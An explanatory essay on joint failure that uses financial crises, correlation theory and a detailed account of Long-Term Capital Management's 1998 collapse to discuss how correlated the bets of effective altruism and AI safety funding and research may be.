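# Joint failure in a crisis: what financial contagion suggests about altruistic movements and AI safety

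## Diversification, correlation and a movement's portfolio of bets

Joint failure is the failure of several undertakings because of the same event or the same mistaken assumption. Economists know it best from financial crises, in which assets that had moved independently fell together and investors who had spread their money widely lost it anyway. This happened at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, in mortgage securities in 2008 and among cryptocurrency firms in 2022. Something similar could happen to a movement of people trying to do good. Its members may give money, do research and lobby governments in many different ways, but how diversified the movement is depends on how likely those efforts are to fail together.

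The movement has two overlapping parts. Effective altruism is a community of people who use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its funding and its members' careers go largely to global poverty, factory farming and catastrophic risks. AI safety is technical, policy and institutional work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Many people in AI safety do not consider themselves effective altruists, but the two groups share funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It supplies most of the funding associated with effective altruism, according to *Doing good together*, a guide to coordination from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

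### Expected value, variance and correlation

A bet is any project, grant, investment or career whose outcome is uncertain when someone chooses it. Its expected value is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* compares a 10% chance of saving 200 lives with a 90% chance of saving 10. The first saves 20 lives in expectation and the second saves 9, so a person who cares only about expected value chooses the first.

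Expected value leaves out how far the result may land from the average. Variance measures this as the probability-weighted average of each possible outcome's squared distance from the average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the original units, and is 60 lives for the long shot and 3 for the safe option. Someone who takes the long shot once will most likely save nobody.

Correlation describes how closely two outcomes move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification* (Medo, Yeung and Zhang, 2008) uses the standard formula, which takes the average of the product of the two returns, subtracts the product of their averages, and divides the result by the product of their standard deviations. Independent bets have a correlation of 0, but bets with a correlation of 0 aren't necessarily independent, because 0 rules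 out only a linear relation. Suppose two projects each have a 10% chance of failing, whatever the correlation between them. If they are independent, both fail 1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, both fail 5.5% of the time, and at a correlation of 1, both fail 10% of the time.

### The limit on what diversification can do

Diversification means spreading resources over bets that are unlikely to fail at the same time. The intuition comes from the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent outcomes settles close to the expected value. In *Portfolio Selection* (1952), the economist Harry Markowitz argued that diversification cannot remove all the variance from a portfolio of securities because their returns are "too intercorrelated". An investor therefore cannot be almost certain of earning the expected return just by buying many securities.

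The algebra is short. Take n bets of equal size, each with standard deviation s, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The investor receives the average of the n outcomes. To find its variance, pair every bet with every bet, itself included, which gives n² pairs. The n pairs that match a bet with itself contribute s² each, and the remaining n(n − 1) pairs contribute r·s² each. Add them up, divide by n², and the result is:

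variance of the average = s²/n + (1 − 1/n)·r·s²

The first term comes from each bet's own variance and shrinks towards zero as n grows. The second term rises towards r·s², because the cross-pairs soon far outnumber the bets themselves. Ten bets have 90 cross-pairs, and a hundred bets have 9,900. So for any positive r, adding bets cannot push the standard deviation below s·√r.

| Number of bets | Standard deviation at r = 0 | at r = 0.1 | at r = 0.7 |
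|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s | 1.00s | 1.00s |
| 10 | 0.32s | 0.44s | 0.85s |
| 100 | 0.10s | 0.33s | 0.84s |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.32s | 0.84s |

Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves about a third of the original spread in returns, which adding more holdings cannot remove. At 0.7, an investor with a thousand holdings is barely safer than one with two. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, calls this the "law of the average covariance" (covariance is correlation before dividing by the standard deviations). Under this law, a portfolio's returns will vary widely if its holdings have a strong tendency to move together, however many it has.

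Correlations differ between pairs of real bets, but if the stakes and variances are equal, the average correlation across all pairs can be used as r. Unequal stakes also matter, because a portfolio with nine-tenths of its money in one bet is poorly diversified even if all its bets are independent.

### The effective number of bets

A more intuitive way to state the same result is to ask how many independent bets would carry the same risk. Independent bets have a variance of s²/m, where m is their number. Setting that equal to the formula above and solving for m gives the effective number of bets:

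n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Medo and colleagues call this quantity the effective portfolio size. It approaches 1/r as n grows, so an investor can never have more than ten effective bets at a correlation of 0.1, or about 1.4 at a correlation of 0.7.

They tested the idea on the 30 large American companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, using daily prices from April 2004 to December 2007. The average correlation between two of these stocks was 0.322, which makes the 30 equivalent to about 2.9 independent stocks. A cruder check, dividing the average variance of the individual stocks by the variance of the index, gave 3.3. These were mostly calm years. The same researchers also followed twenty Dow stocks from 1973 to 2008, using a moving one-year window. The equivalent number of independent stocks fell to about two around the crash of October 1987 and peaked at almost seven in 1994. It dipped again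 in the emerging-market crisis of 1997 and when the dot-com bubble burst in 2001–02. The figures for the twenty stocks assume the best possible portfolio weights, and an even split would have given lower ones.

If bets fall into unrelated groups, the effective numbers of the groups add up. A hundred bets with a correlation of 0.7 throughout are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. If the same bets fall into four unrelated groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.7 only inside each group, they are equivalent to 5.6. Adding one bet of a new kind can therefore give more protection than adding dozens of a familiar kind.

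Underestimating the correlation between bets does more harm than overestimating it. Medo and colleagues modelled an investor who sets stakes to maximise long-run growth, on bets that win 55% of the time and have a true correlation of 0.2. Assuming too low a correlation cut growth drastically, and an investor who assumed none could stake so much that they lost wealth over time. Overestimating the correlation by a similar amount reduced growth only mildly.

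### A movement as a portfolio

An ordinary investor cares only about their own portfolio. *Asset Allocation and Leverage for Altruists with Constraints*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that altruists also care how much money other altruists with the same values have. The same applies to work. If two charities want to eliminate the same disease and one fails, the other's success still serves the goal they share. The movement portfolio is the set of all bets that people with a shared altruistic aim are making.

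Altruists have used this idea to encourage one another to take risks. In an early example, 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* (2012), Carl Shulman imagines Sam, a Google engineer tempted to found a company. Shulman draws on a study by the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward of American startups that had received venture capital. The founding teams made $9.2 million on average, but two-thirds of them ended up with less than $1 million. To a founder who wants the money for personal consumption, that gamble is worth only as much as a certain $0.9 million, on a standard assumption about risk aversion. Extra personal spending adds less and less to a founder's life, but the tenth child vaccinated with a donor's money matters as much as the first. Sam the donor can therefore often treat a gift of $1,000 as no better than a 1-in-10 chance of giving $10,000, and he has reason to take the gamble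 provided that his giving stays small relative to his cause.

*Be more ambitious* applies this reasoning to whole careers. 80,000 Hours argues that if thousands of readers each pursued a project with a 10% chance of success, hundreds would succeed, even though most would fail.

Other writers use the portfolio idea to decide who should do what. *Doing good together* describes a "portfolio approach", a name that 80,000 Hours credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt, in which members imagine the community as a single agent, list its best opportunities, work out the ideal allocation of people across them, and move towards whatever is most short-staffed. The guide also recommends spreading out over many problems, because returns diminish as an area fills up, exploring teaches the others something, compromise with people who have different priorities is worthwhile, and visible successes build reputation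 and expertise. These are good reasons, but none of them is protection against everything failing at once. The same is true of the reason Open Philanthropy gave for "worldview diversification", its policy of putting substantial money behind each moral and empirical outlook that it found highly plausible. It was worried that a single cause would soon run into diminishing returns.

In AI safety, the portfolio idea does serve as a guard against being wrong. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argues that nobody knows what advanced AI will look like, so different teams should start from different assumptions to make it likelier that "at least some of us will be right". She judges a line of research partly by whether it covers an assumption that others neglect. For that reason she values the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a theoretical group whose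 approach she describes as somewhat controversial. The writer Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, applies similar reasoning to politics. He writes that any single organisation has to commit to some bet and cannot cover the whole range, and that the AI safety movement has become overcommitted to one political bet because it lacks breadth.

Nobody manages effective altruism's portfolio of bets. *If Professional Investors Missed This*, by the blogger jefftk, describes the movement as a collection of individuals and organisations with similar goals rather than a unified whole. A fund manager who notices that two holdings depend on the same thing can sell one of them, but in a movement the two holdings may be organisations that have never shared information with each other.

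### The assumption of independence

We can expect hundreds of successes only if the projects fail for largely separate reasons. Medo and colleagues construct correlated bets by adding a hidden bet, which nobody holds, and letting its outcome shift the odds of all the others.

Suppose a thousand people each pursue a project with a 10% chance of success. If the projects are independent, about 100 succeed, give or take ten or so. Now suppose the projects all depend on a hidden condition that is favourable one time in ten. Each project has a 55% chance of success if the condition is favourable and a 5% chance if it is not. Each person's chance of success is still 10%, but the correlation between any two projects is now 0.25. Nine times in ten the movement gets about 50 successes, and one time in ten it gets about 550. The expected number is still 100, and altruists disagree about whether the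 change should trouble them. The change is more clearly bad for Krakovna's goal, which is that somebody should be right. With twenty research programmes at 10% each, the chance that none works is 12% if they are independent and 32% under the hidden condition.

Writing that encourages altruists to take risks sometimes also warns about correlation. *Be more ambitious* notes, in a parenthesis, that gambling with very large sums is less attractive if the gambles are correlated with those of other altruists, as they will be if they all follow the stock market. Paul Christiano's *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* (2013) had made the point more sharply. If he loses 10% of his money in a year, other investors will tend to lose 10% too, and the causes they all support will have less, so being one small donor among a million doesn't protect those causes.

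Projects can also fail together for reasons other than money. Krakovna's research groups differ over how closely future AI systems will resemble present ones, and researchers who test today's systems are mostly betting that the resemblance is strong. This is the hidden bet in the model. If the resemblance is weak, their projects may lose much of their value together, even if they have different methods, staff and funders.

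Three events could each be a common shock, damaging many bets across much of the movement at once: the loss of a major funder, a scandal that destroys trust, and a sudden acceleration or stall in AI progress. A major funder supports projects that otherwise have little to do with each other. A scandal can harm organisations that had no part in it, and a sharp change in AI progress can upset plans that rest on the same forecast.

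Finance is the natural comparison because the portfolio idea comes from there and because market records are detailed. Researchers can use daily stock prices to measure correlations before and during a crash, and they can also reconstruct who held what. Altruistic projects have no comparable records. A hundred projects have 4,950 pairwise correlations, and most of the projects will run once and end in a disputed result. Estimates of how far they would fail together therefore have to rest on what they have in common, such as a funder, a reputation or a forecast. The financial record can suggest which of these shared dependencies are dangerous, but some mechanisms of a crash have no obvious counterpart in altruistic projects, because a grant has no market price and no lender can force its holder to sell it.

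## Why measured correlations rise in a crisis

Researchers who compare correlations before and during a financial crisis usually find that they have risen. For example, Loretan and English noted in *Evaluating changes in correlations during periods of high market volatility* (2000) that the average correlation between a selection of bond yield spreads (the extra interest a bond pays over a safer one) rose from 0.11 in the first half of 1998 to 0.37 after the Russian crisis in August. The crisis may have changed how the bonds were linked, but the higher figure does not prove it, because measured correlations also rise when assets simply move more than usual.

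### Volatility and the measured correlation

Suppose that each day market y moves by half as much as market x, plus a random shock of its own. On quiet days x hardly moves, so y's own shock decides most of y's movement and the two markets look loosely connected. On days when x moves sharply, its effect far outweighs y's own shock, and the markets look closely connected even though the link between them has not changed.

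Brian Boyer, Michael Gibson and Mico Loretan proved a theorem about this in 1999. Let x and y follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to two variables), with each draw independent of the last. Let r be the correlation between them over all draws, and s² the variance of x over all draws. Now keep only the draws in which x falls in some chosen range A, and let s_A² be the variance of x among those. The correlation within the selected draws is:

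r_A = r / √(r² + (1 − r²) · s²/s_A²)

If the selected draws are as volatile as the rest, the expression under the root equals 1 and r_A equals r. If they are more volatile, the root shrinks, so for any positive r, r_A rises above r and approaches 1 as the volatility of x grows without limit. If r is 0, r_A stays at 0 at any volatility, so higher volatility alone cannot create a correlation.

Loretan and English, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, illustrated the theorem with 1,000 random pairs. Both variables had a variance of 1, and their true correlation was 0.5. They separated the pairs in which one variable, x, was at least 1.96 from zero, which happens about 5% of the time. The correlation was 0.81 among these pairs and 0.45 among the rest.

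The formula gives the same numbers. Among the large moves, the variance of x is about 5.6, so r_A = 0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.75/5.6) = 0.81. Among the others, it is about 0.76, so r_A = 0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.75/0.76) = 0.45. The correlation is higher among the large moves because x accounts for more of the variance of y there. It contributes 1.4 among the large moves and only 0.19 among the others, while y's own shocks always contribute 0.75.

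The same thing happens over time. Loretan and English simulated 2.5 million quarters of 60 trading days each, again with a true correlation of 0.5, and grouped them by how volatile x was. The median measured correlation was 0.36 in the calmest group and 0.61 in the most volatile one.

They then looked at actual daily returns on the German DAX and British FTSE share indices from the start of 1991 to the middle of 1999. To estimate how volatility and correlation would vary if the link between the markets never changed, they drew 60 days at random from the whole record, measured both, and repeated this two million times. Only a few of the 34 actual quarters fell outside the band that contained 90% of the random samples. The test is fairly lenient, since the band is wide enough to hide a modest strengthening of the link. Still, an unchanged link could account for most of the variation in correlation,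 including much of what looked alarming in late 1998.

An investor whose shares all fall together loses the same money whether or not the link between them has changed. But if the link hasn't changed, an investor who knew the true correlation and volatility would already have allowed for the joint losses. Estimates of both from a quiet year would have been too low, making the portfolio look better diversified than it was. Loretan and English warn risk managers about this, and advise them not to leave out unusually calm or turbulent periods when choosing their data.

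### Contagion or interdependence

In *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, Forbes and Rigobon (1999) used the same reasoning to challenge a large literature on stock market crashes. They defined contagion as a significant increase in the correlation between two markets after a shock to one of them. If the markets were just as strongly linked before the shock, they called it interdependence. The distinction matters to investors, who diversify internationally on the assumption that most economic trouble is local. It also matters to the International Monetary Fund, which has a better case for emergency lending if panic is harming countries whose economies are sound.

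Their correction runs the theorem backwards. Let r_c be the correlation measured during the crisis, and δ the proportional increase in the variance of the market where the crisis began. The correlation at ordinary volatility is then:

r = r_c / √(1 + δ(1 − r_c²))

In Loretan and English's example, the variance of x among the large moves is 5.6 times its usual value, so δ is 4.6 and the correction brings the correlation of 0.81 back to 0.5.

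Forbes and Rigobon applied this to three crises. They used two-day average returns because markets around the world are open at different hours, and they controlled for interest rates as a rough proxy for global economic shocks. For each pair of markets, they tested whether the correlation was significantly higher in the crisis window than in the full period.

| Crisis | Source | Crisis window | Other markets tested | Contagion before correction | After correction |
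|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 crash | United States | 17 October to 4 December | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 1994 peso crisis | Mexico | 19 to 31 December | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| 1997 East Asian crisis | Hong Kong | 17 October to 16 November | 27 | 15 | 1 |

After the correction, Italy was the only remaining case of contagion in 1997. The Netherlands is more typical. Its correlation with Hong Kong was 0.35 over the full period and 0.74 in the crisis month, but the correction lowered the crisis-month figure to 0.40. Forbes and Rigobon repeated the tests with different dates, different controls, returns in local currencies and, for 1997, other Asian markets as the source, and still found almost no contagion.

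However, these results are too weak to support a conclusion of "no contagion." The average corrected correlation with Hong Kong across all the markets still rose from 0.22 in the stable period to 0.32 in the crisis month. For France it rose from 0.25 to 0.60, which did not count as contagion because the estimate was so uncertain. The Mexican crisis window was under two weeks long. Argentina's corrected correlation with Mexico in that window was 0.50, with a standard error of 0.31, so the true value could have been almost anything between zero and one. A test on so few days has little power to detect a change, a problem that *Testing for contagion using correlations* (2001) examines.

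Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia (2005), in *Some Contagion, some Interdependence*, argued that the correction can deduct too much. Hong Kong's stock market moves partly on global news and partly on news that concerns only Hong Kong. Extra volatility from local news lowers its correlation with other markets, but the correction treats all the extra volatility as if it raised the correlation.

In a made-up example, two markets each respond one for one to global news, and each also has its own local shocks. Global news and both sets of local shocks have a variance of 1, so the correlation between the markets is 0.5. In a crisis, the variance of the first market's local shocks triples and the second market becomes twice as sensitive to global news. The measured correlation falls to 0.45, and the correction reduces it to 0.33. A researcher relying on the correction would conclude that the link had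 weakened, even though the second market's response to global news had doubled.

Corsetti and colleagues re-examined the Hong Kong crash using what they considered plausible values for its local shocks. They found contagion in at least five of the 17 countries in their sample, whereas existing tests could not reject interdependence for 16 of them.

In *On the Measurement of the International Propagation of Shocks*, Rigobon (1999) used a method that allows for feedback between markets and for unobserved common causes. He found that the links between 36 stock markets stayed "relatively stable" through three major crises, including those of 1994 and 1997, which supports the original result. But in *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, Rigobon (2016) later called the distinction between contagion and interdependence "tenuous". Researchers count the links in their model as interdependence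 and whatever is left over as contagion. If their model included trade but not banks, they would classify a crisis that spread through a shared bank as contagion, and adding banks to the model would turn it into interdependence. He thinks most economists agree on a narrower idea, "shift-contagion", in which shocks spread more strongly during a crisis than before it, but he knows of no single technique that solves all the problems of measuring it.

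Higher volatility seems to explain much of the rise in measured correlations during these crises, though in some countries the links probably did get stronger. How much they strengthened is unresolved, but that matters less for our purposes than it does to economists, because a portfolio can be badly exposed through ordinary links alone.

### Tail dependence

The theorem gives the same result for rises and falls, but in real markets correlations are higher in falls. Page and Panariello (2018), in *When Diversification Fails*, compared American shares with those of other developed countries, using monthly returns from January 1970 to June 2017. The correlation between the two was +87% in the worst 1% of months for American shares and −17% in the best 1%.

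A normal distribution cannot produce this difference, because it is symmetrical and the correlation in the best months has to match the correlation in the worst. The theorem also doesn't predict a high correlation at either end. Loretan and English grouped big rises with big falls, which made x extremely variable within the group. The worst 1% of months are all terrible and differ little from each other, so the variance of x among them is about a tenth of its variance across all months. A true correlation of 0.5 would show up there as roughly 0.18. Volatility in normally distributed returns therefore cannot explain the +87%.

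The exact figure deserves some caution because the record covers only 570 months, so the worst 1% is about six of them. To get a steadier estimate, Page and Panariello gave the most extreme months the most weight and the others progressively less. They treated simulated normally distributed data the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the result still depends heavily on a few crashes.

The tendency of extreme losses to happen together is called tail dependence. One way to measure it is to take the chance that one asset has an extreme loss when another does, and see how that chance changes as the definition of "extreme" gets stricter. Suppose two assets have a joint normal distribution and a correlation of 0.5. If one has a month among its worst 5%, there is a 24% chance that the other does too. For the worst 1% the chance is 13%, and for the worst 0.1% it is 5%. It keeps falling towards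 zero, so under a normal distribution the most extreme losses rarely happen together. With tail dependence, the chance levels off above zero, however strict the definition.

Page and Panariello cite several studies that support this. Currencies, for example, crash together more often than a joint normal distribution would predict. Ordinary correlations do not measure this tendency, because two pairs of assets can have the same overall correlation and very different chances of crashing together.

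Losses should behave differently from gains for at least two reasons. One is built into some assets. A company that is doing well pays its bondholders only the agreed interest, so a rise in its share price means little to them. If the company nears bankruptcy, the bondholders can expect to end up with whatever is left of it, and the price of their bonds starts to follow the company's fortunes much as a share price would. This effect, which the economist Robert Merton described in 1974, doesn't require anyone to panic or change their behaviour.

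The other reason is that investors panic. Page and Panariello suggest that investors pay attention to the differences between assets in normal times but often sell anything risky in a panic. This is a conjecture, although evidence that sentiment towards shares and corporate bonds swings together gives it some support.

### Do all correlations go to one?

An old saying among investors is that all correlations go to one in a crisis. Page and Panariello call it "both an oversimplification and an exaggeration", but when they compared American shares with real estate, corporate bonds, hedge funds, emerging-market shares and several other risky assets, the correlation in each case was much higher in the worst months for shares than in the best ones. The same was true of all seven styles of hedge fund they examined, including the "market neutral" funds that are supposed to avoid following the market.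 Page and Panariello work for an asset manager, T. Rowe Price, and recommend strategies of a kind that asset managers sell. But Loretan and English mention an earlier study of international share markets, by François Longin and Bruno Solnik, that found a similar pattern, with higher correlations than the theory predicts in large falls but not in large rises.

American government bonds were the important exception. When shares fell sharply, bond prices tended not to follow, because frightened investors bought bonds. Shares gave bondholders much less protection, since share prices often fell when bond prices did.

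Treasury bonds still protected investors in the early weeks of the COVID-19 crash. Kazemi (2020), in *Did Correlations Among Asset Classes Approach 1 During COVID-19 Crash?*, rejected the claim that diversification had disappeared. Between 20 February and 12 March 2020, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 19% and an index of foreign shares fell by 24%, but long-dated Treasury bonds gained 8%. An investor with 60% in the S&P 500 and 40% in those bonds would have lost about 8%, while one who held only a mix of the two share indexes would have lost at least 19%.

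Kazemi also argued that correlations between share markets had not really risen. The correlation between American and foreign shares went from 60% to 75%, and he attributed the whole increase to volatility. His arithmetic is wrong, because with the increase in volatility he gives, Forbes and Rigobon's formula would predict a correlation of about 97%. So there is no sign that American shares gained influence over foreign ones, but foreign shares must also have had much larger shocks of their own than usual, which the simple model assumes does not happen.

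In *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian, Kramer and Malik (2026) find that shares and government bonds have tended to fall together in times of stress since about the end of 2019. The change is clearest in the United States, but they also find it to varying degrees in Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. They blame inflation and the large amounts of debt that governments have issued to fund their deficits. Some investors looking for safety have turned to gold and the Swiss franc. Some funds borrow heavily on the assumption that bonds will offset losses on shares, so if both fall, these funds may have to sell other assets too.

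Treasuries rose in the panic of early 2020, so the change since 2019 is a tendency, not a rule. The kind of shock seems to matter. Fear of a recession makes investors want safe bonds, whereas inflation and rising interest rates hurt both bonds and shares. Page and Panariello pointed out in 2018 that the two mostly moved together in the 1970s and 1980s, and warned that this could happen again. An investor who relied on the years from 2000 to 2019 would have had two decades of evidence, including two severe crashes, for a hedge that then became much less dependable. Even data that includes crises may not include the relevant kind.

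### Bets with no price history

The lesson about calm records also applies to an altruistic movement. If twenty organisations have the same main funder, and its budget has barely changed for ten years, their fortunes will differ because of their staff, ideas and luck, and they will look nearly independent. The funder's budget is x in the theorem, and because x has hardly moved, those ten years contain almost no information about what would happen to the organisations if the budget halved. The same is true of a shared reputation that nobody has yet attacked, or a shared forecast about AI that events have not yet tested.

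The methods for quantifying this risk cannot be used on two research agendas that each run once, because the methods need many pairs of outcomes and the agendas provide only one. Even with many pairs, the estimates are imprecise. In Loretan and English's simulated quarters of average volatility, 90% of the estimates from 60 pairs fell between 0.34 and 0.64 when the true correlation was 0.5. The agendas also have no ordinary period to compare with a crisis, so researchers cannot apply a correction like Forbes and Rigobon's or estimate how the agendas would behave in their worst 1% of outcomes.

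A movement can still use Loretan and English's advice on stress tests, which was to calculate losses using the correlations that hold in turbulent times. It can assume that the bad event has already happened and go through its projects one by one. Anyone with access to the accounts of the twenty organisations could find out which would run out of money within a year if the funder left, without estimating a correlation. Doing the same for a wrong assumption about AI is much harder, because research groups do not keep records of what their work takes for granted.

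## Long-Term Capital Management: imitators holding the same positions

Unrelated assets can become linked when the same investors own them. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, traded in bonds, mortgages, share options and company mergers around the world, and in calm years the returns on these trades were almost unrelated. In August 1998 nearly all of them lost money together, and the fund lost 44% of its capital in a month. Many other firms held the same trades, and when some of them sold, prices moved against the rest.

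*Arbitrage*, a chapter of the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's book *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), reconstructs this process from interviews with the fund's partners and their rivals. John Meriwether, who had led a very profitable group of bond traders at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, ran the fund. His partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. The fund started trading in February 1994 and earned its investors 42.8% after fees in 1995 and 40.8% in 1996.

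### A convergence trade

LTCM looked for pairs of nearly equivalent assets with different prices. It bought the cheaper one and short-sold the more expensive one, meaning it borrowed the asset, sold it, and planned to buy it back later at a lower price. This is called a convergence trade, and it makes money if the two prices move closer together.

Royal Dutch and Shell Transport were listed companies that jointly owned one oil group. Under a 1907 agreement, they split its net income 60:40. Shares in either company were therefore claims on the same income, but in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than that split implied.

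Suppose a slice of the group's income costs $100 through Shell shares and $108 through Royal Dutch shares. The fund buys the first and short-sells the second. If the premium disappears, the fund makes $8 before costs, whatever price the two holdings settle at. A fall in the price of oil would hurt both companies, so the fund would lose on its Shell shares and gain about as much on the Royal Dutch shares it had sold. The main danger is that the premium grows. If it rose to 17% while Shell's price stayed the same, the fund would be down $9 on paper.

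Holding the trade also lost money, because the extra dividends from the Shell shares did not cover the financing cost. LTCM needed the premium to shrink, and expected a change in British tax law to remove much of the reason for it.

The profits on such trades are tiny compared with the sums involved, so LTCM used leverage, trading mostly with borrowed money. One of its trades in interest-rate swaps (contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones) was a $5 billion position backed by $100–125 million of its own capital. The trade made $35 million, which was 0.7% of the position but 28–35% of the capital. Early in 1998 the fund as a whole held about $27 of assets for every dollar of capital, roughly the average for the five biggest investment banks at the end of that year. At that ratio, the fund would have had less than $4 of its own money behind the $100 of Shell shares, and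 the $9 loss would have been more than twice that amount. LTCM could absorb such a loss on one trade if the others did not lose at the same time.

### How diversified the fund was

LTCM estimated its value-at-risk, a standard measure of how much a portfolio could lose over a given period with a given probability. For a fund with many positions, the estimate depends mainly on the correlations between them. In five years of data, these were typically 0.1 or lower. The partners did not expect the future to match the past exactly, so they used correlations of about 0.3 in their analyses. Richard Leahy, one of the partners, said the correlations jumped to around 0.7 in the crisis.

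The fund had 13 major positions in August 1998. If they had been of equal size, the formula for the effective number of bets gives these results:

| Correlation | Where the figure comes from | Effective number of bets | Standard deviation of the portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Five years of data | 5.9 | 0.41s |
| 0.3 | LTCM's safety margin | 2.8 | 0.60s |
| 0.7 | The crisis | 1.4 | 0.85s |

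Here s is the standard deviation of a single position. Share options and swaps accounted for about two-thirds of the losses, so the real portfolio was less evenly spread than this, and the true effective numbers were probably lower.

LTCM's safety margin was substantial, because it had already halved the number of effective bets. However, the jump in correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 cannot explain the whole loss. The fund's risk model put the volatility of its capital at 14.5% a year, or about 4.2% a month. In August the fund lost 44%, more than ten times that monthly figure. Raising the correlation to 0.7 would have increased the figure to about 6%, still only about a seventh of the loss. The individual positions must also have moved much further than the model allowed for.

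Higher volatility alone could have raised the measured correlations, but by the formula in the previous section, the standard deviation would have to rise almost tenfold to take a correlation from 0.1 to 0.7. LTCM had observed a standard deviation of about 12 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year in dollar swap spreads, one of its main markets. A swap spread is the gap between the fixed interest rate on a swap and the yield on a similar government bond. Dollar swap spreads rose by 23 basis points between June–July and September, roughly four times the usual movement over that length of time. That was extreme but well short of tenfold, so the links themselves had probably changed.

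### From imitation to forced selling

Meriwether's group already had imitators when it was at Salomon. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at the rival bank Goldman Sachs from 1985 to 1987, told MacKenzie that traders with weaker models learned from the group's trades. If the group bought a mortgage bond that looked barely worth buying, he said, they concluded that the group's model must value the bond more highly, and adjusted their own model to see if it could produce the same answer. LTCM's success made imitation more attractive. In January 1998 a new fund, Convergence Asset Management, raised $700 million in a single month from investors who had been unable to get into LTCM.

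LTCM tried to hide its trades, for example by using different banks for the two halves of a trade. But rivals could end up with similar trades without seeing LTCM's, because anyone looking for the same kind of price discrepancy would often find the same examples. Academics had discussed the Royal Dutch premium before LTCM existed. Costas Kaplanis, Salomon's head of global arbitrage in 1998, described many of the popular positions as "consensus trades". Together, other firms held much of LTCM's portfolio, though none held all of it.

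At first the imitators probably helped LTCM, since their purchases pushed prices together faster, but they also made new opportunities harder to find. At the end of 1997 LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors without reducing its positions much, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' report *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). That left $4.8 billion of capital to support roughly the same trades.

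The first large sales came from Salomon, for reasons unrelated to LTCM's condition. The Travelers Corporation had bought Salomon in 1997, and its chairman, Sanford Weill, closed Salomon's American arbitrage desk after it lost about $200 million in the first half of 1998. Salomon announced the closure on 7 July and had another department sell the desk's portfolio. That department was not accountable for the resulting losses, so it sold quickly, which lowered prices for every firm with similar positions.

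On 17 August Russia defaulted on its rouble debt and devalued the currency. LTCM's losses in Russia were modest, but other firms lost far more (about $1.3 billion at Credit Suisse), and some sold unrelated positions to meet their lenders' demands. Investors who feared a major bank might fail also rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets. LTCM had usually short-sold such assets and bought riskier equivalents, so its losses grew.

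LTCM's partners had known that a panic could widen price gaps. They had required investors to leave their money in the fund for at least three years, so that it could wait for the gaps to close. They also assumed that wider gaps would attract new buyers, who would limit the damage. In fact most other arbitrageurs responded to their losses by selling, for several reasons:

- Senior managers lost their nerve. A large British bank abandoned its bet on sterling swap spreads, which hurt both Salomon and LTCM, although the bank would probably have made money by holding the position until it expired.
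- Hedge funds without a long lock-up expected their investors to leave if they saw large losses.
- Falling prices obliged funds to hand over more collateral, and some had to sell assets to raise it.
- Trading desks that reached their value-at-risk limits had to reduce their positions, whatever they thought these were worth.

Each sale moved prices further and pushed other holders closer to selling. The premium on Royal Dutch shares, which LTCM expected to shrink, at times rose above 17%. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August alone, as swap spreads widened and a merger it had bet on fell through. Nothing had invalidated the reasoning behind the Royal Dutch trade, and the premium vanished in the spring of 2001, but LTCM could not wait that long.

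### The run on the fund

By the end of August LTCM had $2.3 billion of capital and more than $125 billion of assets, or over $54 for each dollar of capital. The losses had doubled its leverage without any new borrowing.

On 2 September Meriwether sent investors a letter reporting the losses and inviting them to put in more money, because the opportunities were now unusually good. The letter was on the internet within minutes. That day the price of hurricane bonds, which pay insurers if a hurricane strikes, fell by 20%, although hurricanes had become no more likely. Traders knew that LTCM owned some of the bonds and might have to sell them.

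The fund's trading partners could also drain its cash directly. Most of its contracts required whichever side lost money when prices changed to transfer collateral to the other. By September hardly anyone was trading some of these assets, so a wide range of prices was plausible. The banks had an incentive to choose prices that were bad for LTCM, because they would keep the collateral if the fund failed.

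LTCM had sold banks long-term options on stock market indexes. These options gain value when traders expect larger market movements. The higher a bank valued its options, the more collateral it could demand from LTCM. One banker told the author Nicholas Dunbar, whom MacKenzie quotes, that his bank deliberately used the highest figure it could and that everybody else did the same. LTCM could dispute a price by asking three other dealers for quotations, but those dealers also expected it to fail. LTCM lost about $1 billion on index options in September, nearly half of its losses that month.

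The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's largest trading partners together, and on 23 September fourteen of them agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. They acted mostly out of self-interest. LTCM had estimated that a default would cost its top 17 counterparties a combined $3 billion to $5 billion, and closing so many contracts at once could have moved prices against them in other markets. Tepper and Borowiecki (2014) later found that forced liquidation of the fund did threaten to destabilise some markets, especially those for bank funding and share-price volatility. The new owners sold the portfolio gradually and finished in December 1999.

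### Overlapping positions or a flight to safety

The usual explanation is that Russia's default in August 1998 frightened investors everywhere into seeking safe, liquid assets, so a fund that had sold such assets and bought riskier ones was bound to lose on many trades at once. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that LTCM was diversified across the world's markets but not across strategies, because nearly everywhere it was betting that price gaps between risky and safe assets would shrink.

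MacKenzie accepts that this flight to safety happened, but thinks the break-up of a "superportfolio" caused additional losses. He uses that term for the partly overlapping positions held by LTCM and its imitators. *How to Lose Money in the Financial Markets*, an article for investment analysts, likewise attributes part of LTCM's trouble in August 1998 to firms that had imitated it.

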